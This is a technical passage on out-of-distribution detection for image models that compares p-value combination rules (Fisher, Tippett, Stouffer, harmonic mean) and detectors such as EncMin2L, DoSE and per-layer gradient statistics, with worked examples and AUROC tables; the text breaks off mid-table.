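Typicality and the score statistic have very different scales. The diagonal score statistic averages about 1 per model parameter on the training set, so it is in the millions for a deep model, while typicality is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Adding the two would rank inputs in much the same way as the score statistic alone.

Converting each statistic to a p-value puts them all on the same scale. The conversion also needs no tuning, unlike DoSE (Morningstar et al.), which fits densities to the statistics.

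### From statistics to p-values

The procedure has four steps:

1. Arrange every statistic so that higher values are more suspicious, as they already are for typicality and the score statistic.
2. Compute every statistic on each of m held-out inputs.
3. For each statistic, count the held-out inputs whose value is at least as high as the new input's. The p-value is (1 + count)/(m + 1).
4. Merge the new input's p-values into one detection score, and flag the input if the result is low enough.

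Suppose 39 of 999 held-out images have a typicality at least as high as a new image's, and 99 have a score statistic at least as high. The p-values are then 40/1,000 = 0.04 and 100/1,000 = 0.10.

The formula adds 1 to count the new input along with the m held-out inputs. If the new input is in-distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* that this guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. With any one held-out set, the false alarm rate can be somewhat higher or lower.

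Adding 1 also prevents p-values of zero. Bergamin and colleagues subtract the empirical cumulative distribution from 1, which gives zero for any input more extreme than the whole held-out set. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Fisher's method would flag that input regardless of the other tests.

The size of the held-out set limits how small a p-value can be. With the 3,000 images that Bergamin and colleagues held out for most of their datasets, the minimum is 1/3,001, or about 0.0003. Every input more extreme than all the held-out images gets this same p-value, whether it is slightly or far more extreme.

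The held-out images must also not have been used to train the model. Training images tend to have higher likelihoods, so ranking against them could make ordinary new images look out-of-distribution.

For some statistics, such as a flow's latent density, both unusually high and unusually low values can be suspicious. One can then compute a p-value for each direction, double the smaller one, and cap the result at 1.

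### Fisher's product and Tippett's minimum

An in-distribution input's p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, apart from the small steps that ranking introduces. Fisher's and Tippett's methods both rely on this and assume that the tests are independent.

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. The product t = p₁p₂ is not itself a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 makes them smaller even when nothing is wrong. We need the probability that two independent uniform numbers have a product of t or less. If p₁ is below t, the product is below t whatever p₂ is. If p₁ equals some larger value u, then p₂ must be at most t/u. Adding up these cases gives

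t + ∫ₜ¹ (t/u) du = t(1 − ln t).

For k tests whose p-values have product t, the combined p-value is t · Σ (−ln t)ⁱ/i!, with i running from 0 to k − 1. Equivalently, −2 ln t follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. *CODiT* (2022) uses the sum form to detect outliers in time series.

Tippett's method takes the smallest p-value, p_min. All k p-values exceed p_min with probability (1 − p_min)ᵏ, so the combined p-value is 1 − (1 − p_min)ᵏ.

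A third method, Stouffer's, converts each p-value to a z-value, the point on a standard normal distribution with that much probability below it. It then adds the z-values and divides the sum by √k.

The methods can disagree sharply about the same input:

| Method | p-values 0.04 and 0.10 | p-values 0.01 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Tippett | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Stouffer | 0.016 | 0.230 |

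For the p-values 0.04 and 0.10, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.004 × (1 − ln 0.004) = 0.004 × 6.52 = 0.026, and Tippett's gives 1 − 0.96² = 0.078. For 0.01 and 0.90, the combined p-values are 0.009 × 5.71 = 0.051 with Fisher's method and 1 − 0.99² = 0.020 with Tippett's. At a 5% threshold, Fisher's method flags only the first input, which has two moderately low p-values, and Tippett's flags only the second, which has one very low p-value. In Stouffer's method, the 0.90 offsets most of the evidence from the 0.01.

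The difference grows with the number of tests. If ten tests all give p-values of 0.2, Fisher's method flags the input at the 5% level, but Tippett's doesn't, because it requires at least one p-value below 0.005. If nine of the p-values are 0.5, Fisher's method flags the input only when the tenth is below 0.00008, while Tippett's flags it when the tenth is below 0.005. Fisher's method is therefore better suited to outliers that look mildly odd on several statistics, and Tippett's to those that look very odd on one.

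Two papers compare the methods on real images, but with statistics from classifiers and contrastive networks instead of generative models. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) merged 14 statistics from an ImageNet classifier and tested them on eight sources of outliers. Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 0.898, Stouffer's 0.896 and Tippett's 0.885, compared with 0.884 for the best single statistic.

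On four of the eight sources, at least one individual statistic beat Fisher's method, but no statistic did well on all eight. Tippett's method beat Fisher's on photographs of textures (0.972 against 0.964) and of places (0.935 against 0.931), where a few of the statistics were far better than the rest.

Converting the statistics to p-values contributed little in this experiment. When Dadalto and colleagues instead standardised each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then averaged them, the AUROC was 0.893.

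Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 statistics, mostly from contrastive networks, which learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the average AUROC was 0.967 for Fisher's method and 0.955 for the minimum p-value. With SVHN, the averages were 0.993 and 0.988.

The paper also modifies Stouffer's method so that tests on which an input looks normal cancel less of the evidence that it is out-of-distribution. A z-value below −0.25 contributes −z²/2, while a higher one contributes only about z/4. The modified method's average AUROC was within 0.001 of that of Fisher's method on both datasets.

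They also found that using more statistics can make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers for CIFAR-10, their method reached 0.921 with four statistics but 0.906 with all 24.

### When the tests are dependent

Two dependent tests partly repeat the same evidence, and Fisher's method counts the repeated part twice. In the extreme case, where both p-values come from the same test, it combines 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.017. A detector that flagged inputs with a combined p-value of at most 0.05 would then have a false alarm rate of 9.3%. Tippett's method is conservative here, since it combines the same two p-values into 0.098.

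Brown's correction, from 1975, adjusts Fisher's method for dependence. Let F = −2 ln t, where t is the product of the p-values. The average of F on in-distribution data is 2k whether or not the tests are independent. Its variance is 4k for independent tests and larger for positively correlated ones. Brown approximated F by c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, where

c = Var(F) / (2E[F]) and k′ = 2E[F]² / Var(F).

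Both can be estimated from the held-out set. For the p-values 0.04 and 0.10, F is 11.04. If the logarithms of the two p-values have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 12 instead of 8, which gives c = 1.5 and k′ = 2.67. The combined p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.047. With perfect correlation it would be 0.063.

The correction doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same, as Dadalto and colleagues note. It matters only for the false alarm rate. With enough held-out data, one can instead compute the combined score on a fresh batch of held-out inputs and rank the new input's score among theirs. This requires no assumption about dependence.

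The harmonic mean is a different way to merge p-values. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed it as a more powerful alternative to the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With equal weights it is

k / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₖ).

The harmonic mean is 0.057 for the p-values 0.04 and 0.10, and 0.020 for 0.01 and 0.90. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020) treats the minimum, the harmonic mean and the geometric mean as members of one family. Fisher's method ranks inputs by the geometric mean of their p-values and Tippett's ranks them by the minimum, so the harmonic mean is a compromise between the two methods.

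The harmonic mean of p-values is only approximately a p-value. For two independent tests, the exact probability of a harmonic mean of 0.057 or lower is 0.063, and that of 0.020 or lower is 0.021. *Haplotype based testing for a better understanding of the selective architecture*, a genetics paper, converts the harmonic mean to a p-value using the Landau distribution. It also mentions evidence that false alarms can exceed the intended rate under some kinds of dependence, although its own tests showed no large excess.

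### Typicality combined with the score statistic

Bergamin and colleagues used Fisher's method to combine the p-values of a typicality test and a score-statistic test. They tested five FashionMNIST models and five CIFAR-10 models, one of which was a public checkpoint, and classified one image at a time. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the combined statistic F closely followed the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, as it should if the two tests are independent.

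These are the AUROCs, with the plain gradient norm for comparison:

| Training data / outliers | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | PixelCNN++, dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| | PixelCNN++, no dropout | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.771 |
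| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.801 |
| | PixelCNN++, public checkpoint | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.792 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.859 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.784 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.531 |
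| | PixelCNN++, public checkpoint | 0.546 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.523 |
| | Glow, RMSProp | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.555 |
| | Glow, Adam | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.559 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.528 |

Fisher's method beat the better of its two components for three of the five models on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and for three of the five on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It did so for all five on CIFAR-100, but its AUROCs there were below 0.59, so the detector is still of little use on that dataset.

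The more consistent benefit is protection against choosing the wrong statistic. The score statistic was better on FashionMNIST and typicality was usually better on SVHN, which nobody could have known without seeing the outliers. The combined test did much worse than the better statistic only when the other was close to chance. For the Glow trained with RMSProp on FashionMNIST, typicality's AUROC was 0.481, and adding it to the score statistic reduced the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860. The harmonic mean, which gives the smaller p-value more weight, reached 0.885 on that model, but Fisher's method beat it on the other four FashionMNIST models.

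Typicality's AUROC differed between two FashionMNIST Glows trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. It was 0.481 with RMSProp and 0.699 with Adam, although the two models had nearly the same test likelihood, 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension. The score statistic's variation between checkpoints also affects Fisher's method, whose AUROC on SVHN was 0.868 at one checkpoint of the CIFAR-10 Glow trained with RMSProp and 0.828 at another.

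Bergamin and colleagues also trained five copies of the hierarchical VAE with the same settings. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 0.884 and typicality 0.871, whereas typicality scored higher in the table. Fisher's method could therefore easily have won four of the five comparisons instead of three. For the FashionMNIST VAE, an appendix table gives higher AUROCs than the main results, 0.834 for typicality and 0.971 for Fisher's method. The averages over five retrained models, 0.506 for typicality and 0.922 for Fisher's method, are closer to the main results.

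On both PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient norm detected SVHN better than Fisher's method did, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.68 on one of them. But the gradient norm fails on models trained on SVHN, including PixelCNN++. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC on that model was 0.267, against 0.991 for Fisher's method.

Whether combining the tests helps can depend on how the images are resized. CelebA faces have to be shrunk to 32×32 pixels to serve as outliers for CIFAR-10. Fisher's method did worse than the score statistic on all five models when the faces were shrunk with bilinear interpolation, which smooths the image, but it beat both of its component tests on all five with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps hard edges. On the Glow trained with Adam, the AUROC of Fisher's method rose from 0.482 to 0.902. This happened because typicality was at or below chance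 on most of the models with the smoothed faces, but had an AUROC above 0.8 on all of them with the sharper ones.

### EncMin2L: one detector per encoder

In these experiments, both statistics come from the same model. EncMin2L, the detector in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026), instead computes one kind of statistic, the log-likelihood, under several models that receive different descriptions of the image.

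The descriptions come from three pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. CLIP learned to match images with captions and gives 512 numbers, DINOv2 learned from images without labels and gives 768, and ResNet-50 is an image classifier whose second-to-last layer gives 2,048. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained one diffusion model on the raw numbers and another with each number standardised. None of these six models takes pixels as input.

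The detector then works on two levels:

1. Convert each model's log-likelihood to a p-value by ranking it against held-out data, with low likelihoods suspicious.
2. For each encoder, take the smaller of its two p-values.
3. Rank that minimum against the same minimum on held-out inputs. This is necessary because the minimum of two independent uniform p-values averages 1/3 instead of 1/2.
4. Take the smallest of the three resulting p-values, and flag the image if it is below a threshold chosen on held-out data.

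Suppose the two DINOv2 models give an image p-values of 0.010 and 0.030. If 1.2% of held-out images have a minimum of 0.010 or less, the p-value for DINOv2 is 0.012. If the p-values for CLIP and ResNet are 0.40 and 0.70, the detection score is the smallest of the three, 0.012.

### Predicting what each encoder can detect

Bhuyan proposes two diagnostics that require only in-distribution data. The first, η², is the share of the variation in log-likelihood that an image's class explains. If it is high, the detector should be sensitive to unfamiliar kinds of object. Computing η² requires class labels, although the detector uses none. The second, Δμ, is the average drop in log-likelihood after blurring the images and adding noise. If it is high, the detector should be sensitive to corrupted images.

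The table shows both diagnostics alongside the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption.

| Encoder and input | η² | Δμ | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standardised | 0.096 | 282 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, raw | 0.133 | 180 | 0.975 | 0.830 | 0.887 |
| DINOv2, standardised | 0.243 | 81 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
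| DINOv2, raw | 0.154 | 93 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, standardised | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, raw | 0.071 | 691 | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.926 |

Ranking the models by Δμ gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC on CIFAR-10C. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because CIFAR-10C includes blur and noise. The rank correlation between η² and AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.771, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level with six models. The six models are also not independent, since they form three related pairs.

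Bhuyan also suggests that a low η² predicts sensitivity to a complete change of domain, such as to house numbers (SVHN), but the table does not support this. The raw ResNet model has both the lowest η² and the lowest AUROC on SVHN, and the rank correlation between the two across the six models is slightly positive, at 0.2.

A third check is the rank correlation between the models' log-likelihoods on in-distribution images. It is about 0.92 for two models of the same encoder and between 0.17 and 0.39 for models of different encoders. Bhuyan suggests adding an encoder only if its correlation with those already chosen is below 0.5.

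### Results and ablations

Bhuyan compared EncMin2L with several kinds of detector. The joint models are single diffusion models trained on the outputs of all three encoders. Three detectors use a classifier trained on the in-distribution classes. They score an image by the classifier's highest class probability, its energy (computed from all its outputs), or the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average after allowing for the spread of the data. The nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to training images in an encoder's output. The last six rows are published figures for other diffusion-based detectors. VDM uses the features of a ResNet-18, and the others work on pixels.

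With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs are as follows. DTD is a collection of texture photographs.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C | DTD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 alone | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Joint model, smaller | 0.799 | 0.617 | 0.631 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
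| Joint model, larger | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Highest class probability | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.957 | 0.772 |
| Energy | 0.916 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.849 | 0.809 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
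| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.911 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | – | 0.756 | 0.873 |
| VDM | 0.939 | 0.885 | – | 0.946 | – |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.590 | – | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| Dual threshold | 0.944 | 0.560 | – | – | 0.648 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.607 | – | – | 0.834 |
| Projection Regret | 0.993 | 0.775 | – | 0.910 | – |

EncMin2L is the only detector in the table that scores at least 0.94 on SVHN, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10C and DTD. Its six models have 285 million parameters in total, compared with 647 million for the larger joint model. However, the best single encoder does better than EncMin2L on each of SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10C.

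The nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2 beats EncMin2L on SVHN and CIFAR-100 without any diffusion model, and falls behind only on corrupted images. Bhuyan does not report results for combining the three nearest-neighbour detectors, or for applying Fisher's method to the diffusion models' p-values, so it is unclear how much of EncMin2L's result is due to the diffusion models or to the choice of the minimum.

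The results are weaker with CIFAR-100 as the training data:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | DTD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.706 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 alone | 0.923 | 0.642 | 0.995 | 0.947 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.627 | 0.519 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Joint model, larger | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| EncMin2L | 0.892 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highest class probability | 0.741 | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.632 |
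| Mahalanobis distance | 0.483 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.282 |
| Energy | 0.754 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.451 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 0.699 | 0.734 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 0.930 | 0.881 | 0.992 | 0.909 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 0.642 | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.898 |
| EigenScore | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.427 |
| VDM | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.758 | – |
| DiffPath | 0.483 | 0.724 | 0.761 | 0.887 |
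| Dual threshold | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | 0.902 |
| LMD | 0.568 | 0.985 | – | 0.595 |
| Projection Regret | 0.577 | 0.945 | 0.910 | – |

Here the nearest-neighbour detector on DINOv2 beats EncMin2L on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and EncMin2L's AUROC on SVHN is 0.10 lower than that of CLIP alone.

Bhuyan also removed one encoder at a time, again with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

| Encoders | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
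|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.972 |
| Without ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |

Each removal of an encoder lowers AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 on one source of outliers and leaves it the same or slightly higher on the other two. An extra encoder can therefore help detect outliers that the others detect poorly, but it lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on those they already detect.

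### Whether the minimum keeps the power of the best test

Bhuyan proves that, for any source of outliers, the minimum of several p-values is below a given cutoff at least as often as each p-value is separately. The proof is one line, since the minimum is below the cutoff whenever any of the p-values is. Bhuyan concludes that the combination has the detection power of its best encoder. But the comparison uses the same cutoff for the minimum and the single test, and at that cutoff the minimum causes more false alarms than the single test does.

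With a cutoff of 0.05, three independent tests together flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of in-distribution inputs. To hold the total to 5%, each test needs a cutoff of 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 0.017. EncMin2L makes this adjustment automatically because it chooses the threshold from the combined score on held-out data. The proof then guarantees only the power that the best encoder would have at the stricter cutoff.

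The difference can be large. Suppose a statistic follows a standard normal distribution on in-distribution data and outliers raise it by two standard deviations. Used alone at a 5% false alarm rate, it detects 64% of them. If we add two independent tests that do not respond to these outliers and keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, the minimum p-value detects 47%. Bhuyan's encoders are moderately correlated, so the cutoff can be slightly less strict than for independent tests, but some loss remains.

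This also explains the result on SVHN with CIFAR-100 as the training data. DINOv2 and ResNet-50 hurt detection because they sometimes give CIFAR-100 images low p-values, which lowers the threshold. Bhuyan instead attributes the result to these two encoders giving house numbers high likelihoods, but a high p-value from one encoder cannot raise the minimum above CLIP's low p-value. If CLIP's log-likelihoods were normally distributed with its AUROC of 0.903, and the other two encoders were independent and uninformative, the minimum would have an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with the reported 0.806.

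## Fitting a detector to normal data only

Computing a p-value requires deciding whether high values of a statistic, low values, or both are suspicious. A one-class detector learns this from the data: it learns which combinations of a few statistics are typical of in-distribution inputs, then flags any input with an atypical combination. Training it requires no outliers or class labels.

A one-class detector can also find values that are rare without being extreme. Suppose a statistic is close to 10 on half of the in-distribution inputs and close to 30 on the other half. A value of 20 ranks in the middle, so even a two-sided p-value would not flag it, although almost no in-distribution input has a value near 20.

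### DoSE step by step

Morningstar and colleagues named their detector DoSE, for density of states estimation. In statistical physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of a property such as energy. DoSE applies the same idea to statistics like likelihood. An image of a house number may have a very high likelihood, but that value is improbable because few in-distribution images have a likelihood that high.

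The procedure is:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the training images and train the generative model on the rest.
2. Compute each statistic on the images used for training.
3. Fit a density estimate to each statistic separately, or fit a one-class support vector machine to all of them together.
4. Compute the detection score for the training images and the held-out images, and check that the two sets of values agree.
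5. Decide how many held-out images the detector may flag, and set the threshold accordingly.

For a VAE, Morningstar and colleagues use five statistics: the rate, the distortion, the entropy of the code distribution, its cross-entropy with the prior, and an estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 random codes. They derive the random seed from the image, so the same image always gets the same values. For Glow they use the log-likelihood, the latent density and the log-determinant.

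A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves. With n training values tᵢ, the estimated density at t is

(1/(nh)) Σ φ((t − tᵢ)/h),

where φ is the standard normal density and the bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. Take five training values, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and h = 1. The density is 0.198 at 10 and 0.0009 at 15, with logarithms of −1.62 and −7.00.

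DoSE then adds up the log-densities of all the statistics. If two statistics both have these training values, an input with 10 on both gets a total of −3.24, and an input with 10 on one and 15 on the other gets −8.62. Lower totals are more suspicious. Adding log-densities is the same as multiplying densities, which assumes that the statistics are independent.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) does not make this assumption. It uses all the statistics at once to draw one boundary around most of the training points. A setting called ν limits the share of training points that may fall outside. Because the variances of the statistics differ widely, Morningstar and colleagues first whiten them, applying a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated with a variance of 1.

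Whitening magnifies rounding error when one statistic is an exact sum of others, as the log-likelihood of a flow is, because one direction then has no variance apart from that error. Dropping one of the three Glow statistics before whitening is safer.

### A bound on missing the typical set

To support the method, Morningstar and colleagues bound how often an in-distribution input falls outside the typical set. They call an input x typical if −log q(x) is within ε of H[p], where p is the true source, H[p] is its entropy, and q is any density over the inputs.

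Write Y = −log q(X) − H[p] for a random in-distribution input X. The average of Y is KL(p‖q), the divergence of q from the true source, and its variance is the variance of log q(X). Markov's inequality, applied to Y², gives

P(|Y| > ε) ≤ E[Y²]/ε² = (KL(p‖q)² + Var[log q(X)])/ε².

Suppose ε = 10. A density with a divergence of 3 and a standard deviation of 4 has a bound of (9 + 16)/100 = 0.25. Another density fits the source worse, with a divergence of 4, but its standard deviation is only 2, so its bound is (16 + 4)/100 = 0.20. Maximum-likelihood training reduces only the divergence, so it may produce the density with the looser bound.

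Testing a batch of s inputs divides the variance by s. With batches of four, the two bounds become 0.13 and 0.17, and the density that fits better has the tighter bound. A density that works well for testing batches may therefore work poorly for single inputs.

The bound does not show that DoSE detects outliers, because it does not include an outlier distribution. For example, a uniform density gives every input the same value, so that value has zero variance, but the density cannot separate outliers from normal inputs. The bound also depends on the unknown entropy of the true source, and it applies to densities over whole images, whereas DoSE estimates densities of a few statistics. Morningstar and colleagues call their procedure heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from their experiments.

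### How well DoSE detects outliers

These are the AUROCs for single images. The flipped images are test images from the training dataset, turned upside down or mirrored.

| Model | Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | Upside down | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
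| VAE | MNIST | Mirrored | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | Upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

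When the model is trained on CIFAR-10, DoSE detects SVHN much better than the likelihood does. When it is trained on SVHN, where the likelihood already works, DoSE does only slightly worse. Many corrections to the likelihood fail in at least one of these directions. For example, with this Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the background ratio of Ren and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.064 on SVHN, the same as the likelihood, and 0.819 with the datasets swapped.

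The result does not seem to come from lucky training runs. Morningstar and colleagues trained five copies of each model. On the difficult pairs of datasets, all five runs of DoSE with separate densities beat all five runs of every competing method.

The gain on FashionMNIST is less impressive than it looks, because the likelihood of this VAE, whose code has only two dimensions, already reaches 0.931. With larger codes, DoSE did about as well, but the competing methods did substantially worse.

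DoSE remains close to chance on CIFAR-100 and nearly as close on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. It also does worse than the plain likelihood on mirrored MNIST digits. Three summary numbers from a flow evidently carry little information about which objects a photograph shows.

### When a sum hides the outliers

The parts of a likelihood can be more useful than the total. Morningstar and colleagues plotted each image's latent density against its log-determinant for a Glow model trained on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 images formed a cloud noticeably shifted from the CelebA cloud, but along a line on which the sum of the two terms stays constant, so the total does not reflect the shift.

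Suppose faces have an average latent log-density of −4,400 and an average log-determinant of 10,400, each with a standard deviation of 100. A CIFAR-10 photograph with values of −4,900 and 10,900 has the same log-likelihood as the average face, 6,000. Neither the likelihood nor the typicality statistic would flag the photograph, although each term is five standard deviations from its average.

In such a plot, a likelihood threshold accepts everything on one side of a diagonal line, and a typicality threshold accepts a diagonal strip. The CIFAR-10 points lie inside both regions. DoSE can also reject points toward the ends of the strip. Its AUROC with the SVM is 0.949, compared with 0.634 for typicality.

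Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the failure of typicality on this pair to a limitation of deep generative models. The plot shows that the model did capture a difference between the two datasets, but adding the two terms removed it.

### Flow statistics against generic ones

Bergamin and colleagues built a version of DoSE that works with any differentiable model. It fits separate density estimates to typicality and the score statistic, then adds the two log-densities. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.657 and 0.724 for two PixelCNN++ models, 0.851 and 0.859 for two Glow models, and 0.818 for a hierarchical VAE.

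The original DoSE reached 0.973 on the same pair with Glow. The two papers trained different Glow models, but typicality did about equally well on them, with AUROCs of 0.870 in Morningstar and colleagues' experiment and 0.865 and 0.862 in Bergamin and colleagues'. The statistics are therefore more likely than the models to explain the difference of more than 0.11 in DoSE's result.

Changing the combining rule had a smaller effect. Fisher's method gave a higher AUROC than adding the log-densities on all five of Bergamin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models when the outliers came from SVHN, but the gain was at most 0.043, and less than 0.02 on the two Glow models. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, its AUROC was higher on three of five models. On CIFAR-100, the two rules were within 0.01 of each other, and both stayed below 0.60 on every model.

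The flow statistics also lose their advantage on CIFAR-100, where the two generic statistics reached 0.584 and 0.577 with Glow, slightly above the original DoSE's 0.569. Generic statistics also work with models other than flows, unlike Glow's latent density and log-determinant or the statistics that Ahmadian and Lindsten propose in *Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* (2021).

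Bergamin and colleagues expected Fisher's method to do better because typicality and the score statistic are one-sided, meaning that outliers should have high values. A density estimate does not use this knowledge, so it also flags unusually low values. This is a drawback when low values are harmless, but it helps when outliers have unusually small gradients, as they do for some models trained on SVHN.

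### One Gaussian per layer

Dauncey and colleagues use many more statistics, one for every layer of the network. For a layer with parameters θⱼ, the statistic is the squared gradient norm fⱼ = ‖∇_θⱼ log p(x)‖². Their Glow model has 1,353 layers and their diffusion model has 276.

The statistic fⱼ is meant to roughly approximate the score statistic. If the Fisher matrix of a layer is a multiple of the identity, fⱼ is proportional to the score statistic for that layer alone, which should follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the layer has parameters. The logarithm of a chi-squared variable is approximately normal, and the histograms of log fⱼ did look normal.

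Their evidence for the identity approximation is less complete. In small blocks of the Fisher matrix, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. But a parameter in a large layer has thousands of off-diagonal entries, and their combined effect could still matter.

The method is short:

1. Compute log fⱼ for every layer on a held-out set.
2. Record the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ for each layer.
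3. For a new input, compute zⱼ = (log fⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ, the number of standard deviations by which each layer differs from its mean.
4. Use Σ zⱼ² as the detection score.

Dauncey and colleagues use the negative log of the joint Gaussian density, which ranks inputs in the same order as this sum of squared z-values. If three layers have z-values of 0.5, −1 and 3, the sum is 0.25 + 1 + 9 = 10.25, compared with an average of 3 for in-distribution inputs. Because the z-values are squared, unusually small gradients count as much as unusually large ones.

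Multiplying all the parameters in a layer by a constant shifts log fⱼ and μⱼ by the same amount, so the detection score does not change. A layer with very large gradients therefore cannot dominate the score the way it dominates the overall gradient norm. The gradients also do not depend on how the images are represented.

Dauncey and colleagues tested all 20 pairs of training data and outliers that can be formed from five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the batch tests, all five images came from the same dataset, and the detector used the gradient of their summed log-likelihoods. The average AUROCs over the 20 pairs are as follows:

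| Model | Images tested together | Typicality | Layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.726 | 0.852 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.500 | 0.542 |

With single images, the layer gradients beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs for Glow but on only 10 for the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow may have the advantage because it has more layers.

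The averages hide large differences between training sets. This table averages the single-image AUROCs over the four sources of outliers for each:

| Training data | Glow, typicality | Glow, layer gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
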